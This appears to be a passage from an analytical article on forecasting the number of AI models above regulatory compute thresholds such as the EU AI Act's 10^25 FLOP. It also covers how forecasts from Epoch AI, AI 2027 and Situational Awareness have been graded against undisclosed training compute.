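The forecasts are close for the first two years, but both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning also checked 24 historical counts from 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within their 90 percent intervals. But they had fitted the forecasting model to data from those same years, so the check shows only that it can describe the past. In four of the 24 cases, no AI model had reached the threshold and the forecast was zero.

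### Why regulators count models

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", and their developers have had extra duties since August 2025. In the United States, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework set requirements for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP grows from 45 at the end of 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028. A regulator staffed for a few dozen models would need several times as many people or would have to raise the threshold, which the EU's AI Office has the power to do.

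The number of models the law covers differs from the number above a compute threshold. The AI Act doesn't apply to models available only outside the EU, such as in China, and may not cover image and video generators. On the other hand, when a company modifies someone else's model, EU guidelines treat the result as a distinct model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Modifications that large were rare when developers used 1 percent of their compute for post-training, but they could become common as post-training grows.

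Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier. If regulators covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, the median forecast would be a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35. A steady number suits a regulator with a fixed staff. But a moving threshold makes less sense if a model's danger depends on its absolute capabilities, since a model that was risky in 2025 does not become safer when larger ones are built.

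A moving threshold also requires regulators to know the size of the largest run. If Grok 4 is the largest run, the threshold would be 5×10²⁵ FLOP. If a company had secretly trained a model with ten times Grok 4's compute, the threshold should be 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 would barely qualify.

Better training methods create a different problem, because they can let frontier models fall below a compute threshold. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in early December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases far less. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed those models, including some that had advanced the frontier.

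backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, argued that this was bad news for international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed 3×10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, he reasoned, matching it would still take 10²⁶. These figures are his guesses, but the calculation shows how quickly algorithmic progress can undermine a fixed threshold.

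### Scoring the counts

The forecasts for 10²⁵ FLOP have held up well so far. Kumar and Manning's 90 percent interval for the end of 2025 was 32 to 64 models. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had identified 33 and couldn't rule out another 22, though it thought those were probably below the threshold.

The forecasts for 10²⁶ FLOP look too high. Only three models have published estimates above that level: Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The estimate for Opus 4 is speculative, and McCandlish's statement makes it doubtful. He was describing models from 2026, but if most of Anthropic's newer and better models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, Opus 4 probably did too. That would leave two models, both from xAI. Epoch AI had forecast 10 by the start of 2026, and two is also just below Kumar and Manning's interval.

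The true number may well be higher, because Epoch AI's list of large models ends in mid-2025 and includes eight models without a compute estimate, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it would have reached 10 by the start of 2026 only if at least seven models, counting both those eight and any released later in 2025, had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

Reaching 30 by January 2027 looks even less likely. Only a few companies have enough chips to train such models regularly. Anthropic, one of the largest, has mostly stayed below the threshold, and the Chinese models with published figures in 2025 used about a tenth of it or less. Epoch AI's conservative scenario, with about 10 models, seems closer to the truth, although it assumed disappointing AI progress and flat investment, neither of which happened. If the count does end up near 10, it will be because developers found ways to make better models without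 larger training runs.

An earlier projection was only slightly off. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* calculated that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing 4x a year. The first known model to do so, Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

The count can also fall when Epoch AI revises its estimates, so forecasting it partly means forecasting those revisions. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning reported two public models above 10²⁶ FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimates. Of the models released by then, Epoch AI's later list puts only Grok-3 above that threshold.

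### What AI 2027's authors found

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in early 2026, compares how fast each quantity grew with the rate predicted in the group's own scenario. Overall, progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run.

The authors' best guess was that no leading company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5, but they stressed that they were very unsure. Epoch AI lists Grok-3 at seven times GPT-4.5's compute. Both can be right only if GPT-4.5 used much more compute than Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate, or if xAI doesn't count as a leading company. A grader who used Epoch AI's figures could therefore grade this prediction higher than the authors did.

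The overall grade depends heavily on how much weight compute gets. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, and counting all 15 equally raises the average pace to 75 percent and the median to 84 percent. The authors instead averaged within each category first, which gave 58 to 66 percent, because they considered compute less central than other measures. Most of their uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of compute. Their reason is sensible, and their method made their scenario look less accurate, but someone defending the scenario could still quote the higher number from the same data.

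A repeat of the exercise later in 2026 put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent. It no longer included the compute predictions for late 2025, and it left a prediction about a Chinese company's compute ungraded because there was too little data. These changes to the set of predictions make it harder to tell how much of the change in the score comes from faster progress.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions know best what they meant, but they also decide which predictions count and how to read unclear ones. Outsiders can check the arithmetic more easily than those choices. The AI 2027 team published each prediction with its grade so that others could disagree.

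### Situational Awareness and the half order of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He projected that effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, with physical compute and algorithmic progress each contributing about half an order of magnitude.

A year later, Nathan Delisle checked the calculation and found rough support for the pace, with individual models within about half an order of magnitude of the trend. Aschenbrenner projected that physical compute would grow by half an order of magnitude a year, so a model could arrive a year early or late and still be within that range. With so much scatter, a grader needs several years of data to distinguish his rate from one half as fast.

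The grade for physical compute also depends on the end date the grader chooses. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest known training run grew 24-fold, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, slightly faster than he projected. Extending the period to December 2026 with no larger run lowers growth to less than 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, slower than he projected.

His rate of algorithmic progress, about 3.2x a year, is close to the common estimate of 3x. Other estimates range from 1.6x to 60x, so a grader could mark his rate right, too high or far too low, depending on the method.

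Spending is his clearest success among the inputs. By mid-2026, investment in AI had exceeded his projections. AI companies' revenue was still below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched, but that assessment could soon be outdated. Anthropic's annualized revenue, reported at about $20 billion in the spring, had passed $47 billion by May.

Scorecards like these tend to favor claims with numbers in them. *Situational Awareness* also argued that secrecy about algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead, and the grade for that claim depends on how long a "lasting" lead must be. A grader can accept the most defensible reading or the one a careful reader would have taken away in 2024. Input forecasts avoid much of this ambiguity, so they are attractive to grade, but they can also influence an overall score more than their importance justifies.

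Numerical forecasts can have unclear terms too. Epoch AI's forecast covered models that would "hypothetically" qualify for its notable list, but it extrapolated from models with known compute. Epoch AI has since raised the number of citations a model needs to count as notable from 1,000 to 5,000. This doesn't affect models above 10²⁶ FLOP, which qualify on cost, but it could reduce the count at lower compute thresholds. Forecasters can prevent disputes over terms by saving a copy of the definitions and stating in advance which source they will use to grade the forecast.

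### Outcomes that stay secret

No definition helps if developers don't release the number. Nesov, an outsider, had guessed from prices and likely profit margins that the Opus 4 series took about 3×10²⁶ FLOP. A single sentence from a developer, in McCandlish's post, then had a bigger effect on his forecast than a year of indirect evidence. He roughly halved his estimate of the chip time, and lowered his forecast for a leading model trained in 2027 from 6×10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic to about 1.5×10²⁷ in 16-bit arithmetic.

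That sentence was still vague. It covered only "most" models, so several could be above the limit, and Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, are. A grader also can't tell from an upper limit whether a typical model used 9×10²⁵ FLOP or 2×10²⁵. According to backslashN, McCandlish did clarify that the figure includes post-training.

Companies have started to release related measurements. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. He was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's curve in November and proposed that companies use such measures to decide when to slow down.

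Outsiders can't infer a model's training compute from its loss alone, because a company can lower loss with better methods as well as with larger runs. If companies released both figures for each model, outsiders could measure algorithmic progress at the frontier directly and grade forecasts of compute and algorithms separately.

Anthropic's chart also includes three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that it hasn't released, 机器之心 reported. Epoch AI assumes in its model counts that the largest models are usually public. The three unreleased models could be larger than Grok 4, or their lower loss could come from better methods. Grading a forecast for the end of 2026 may have to wait until Anthropic releases them, and perhaps longer, since it may not disclose their compute even then.

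Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute between uses. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and check such figures. If the evaluators could also confirm the size of its largest training run, forecasters would no longer have to infer it from test scores and prices.
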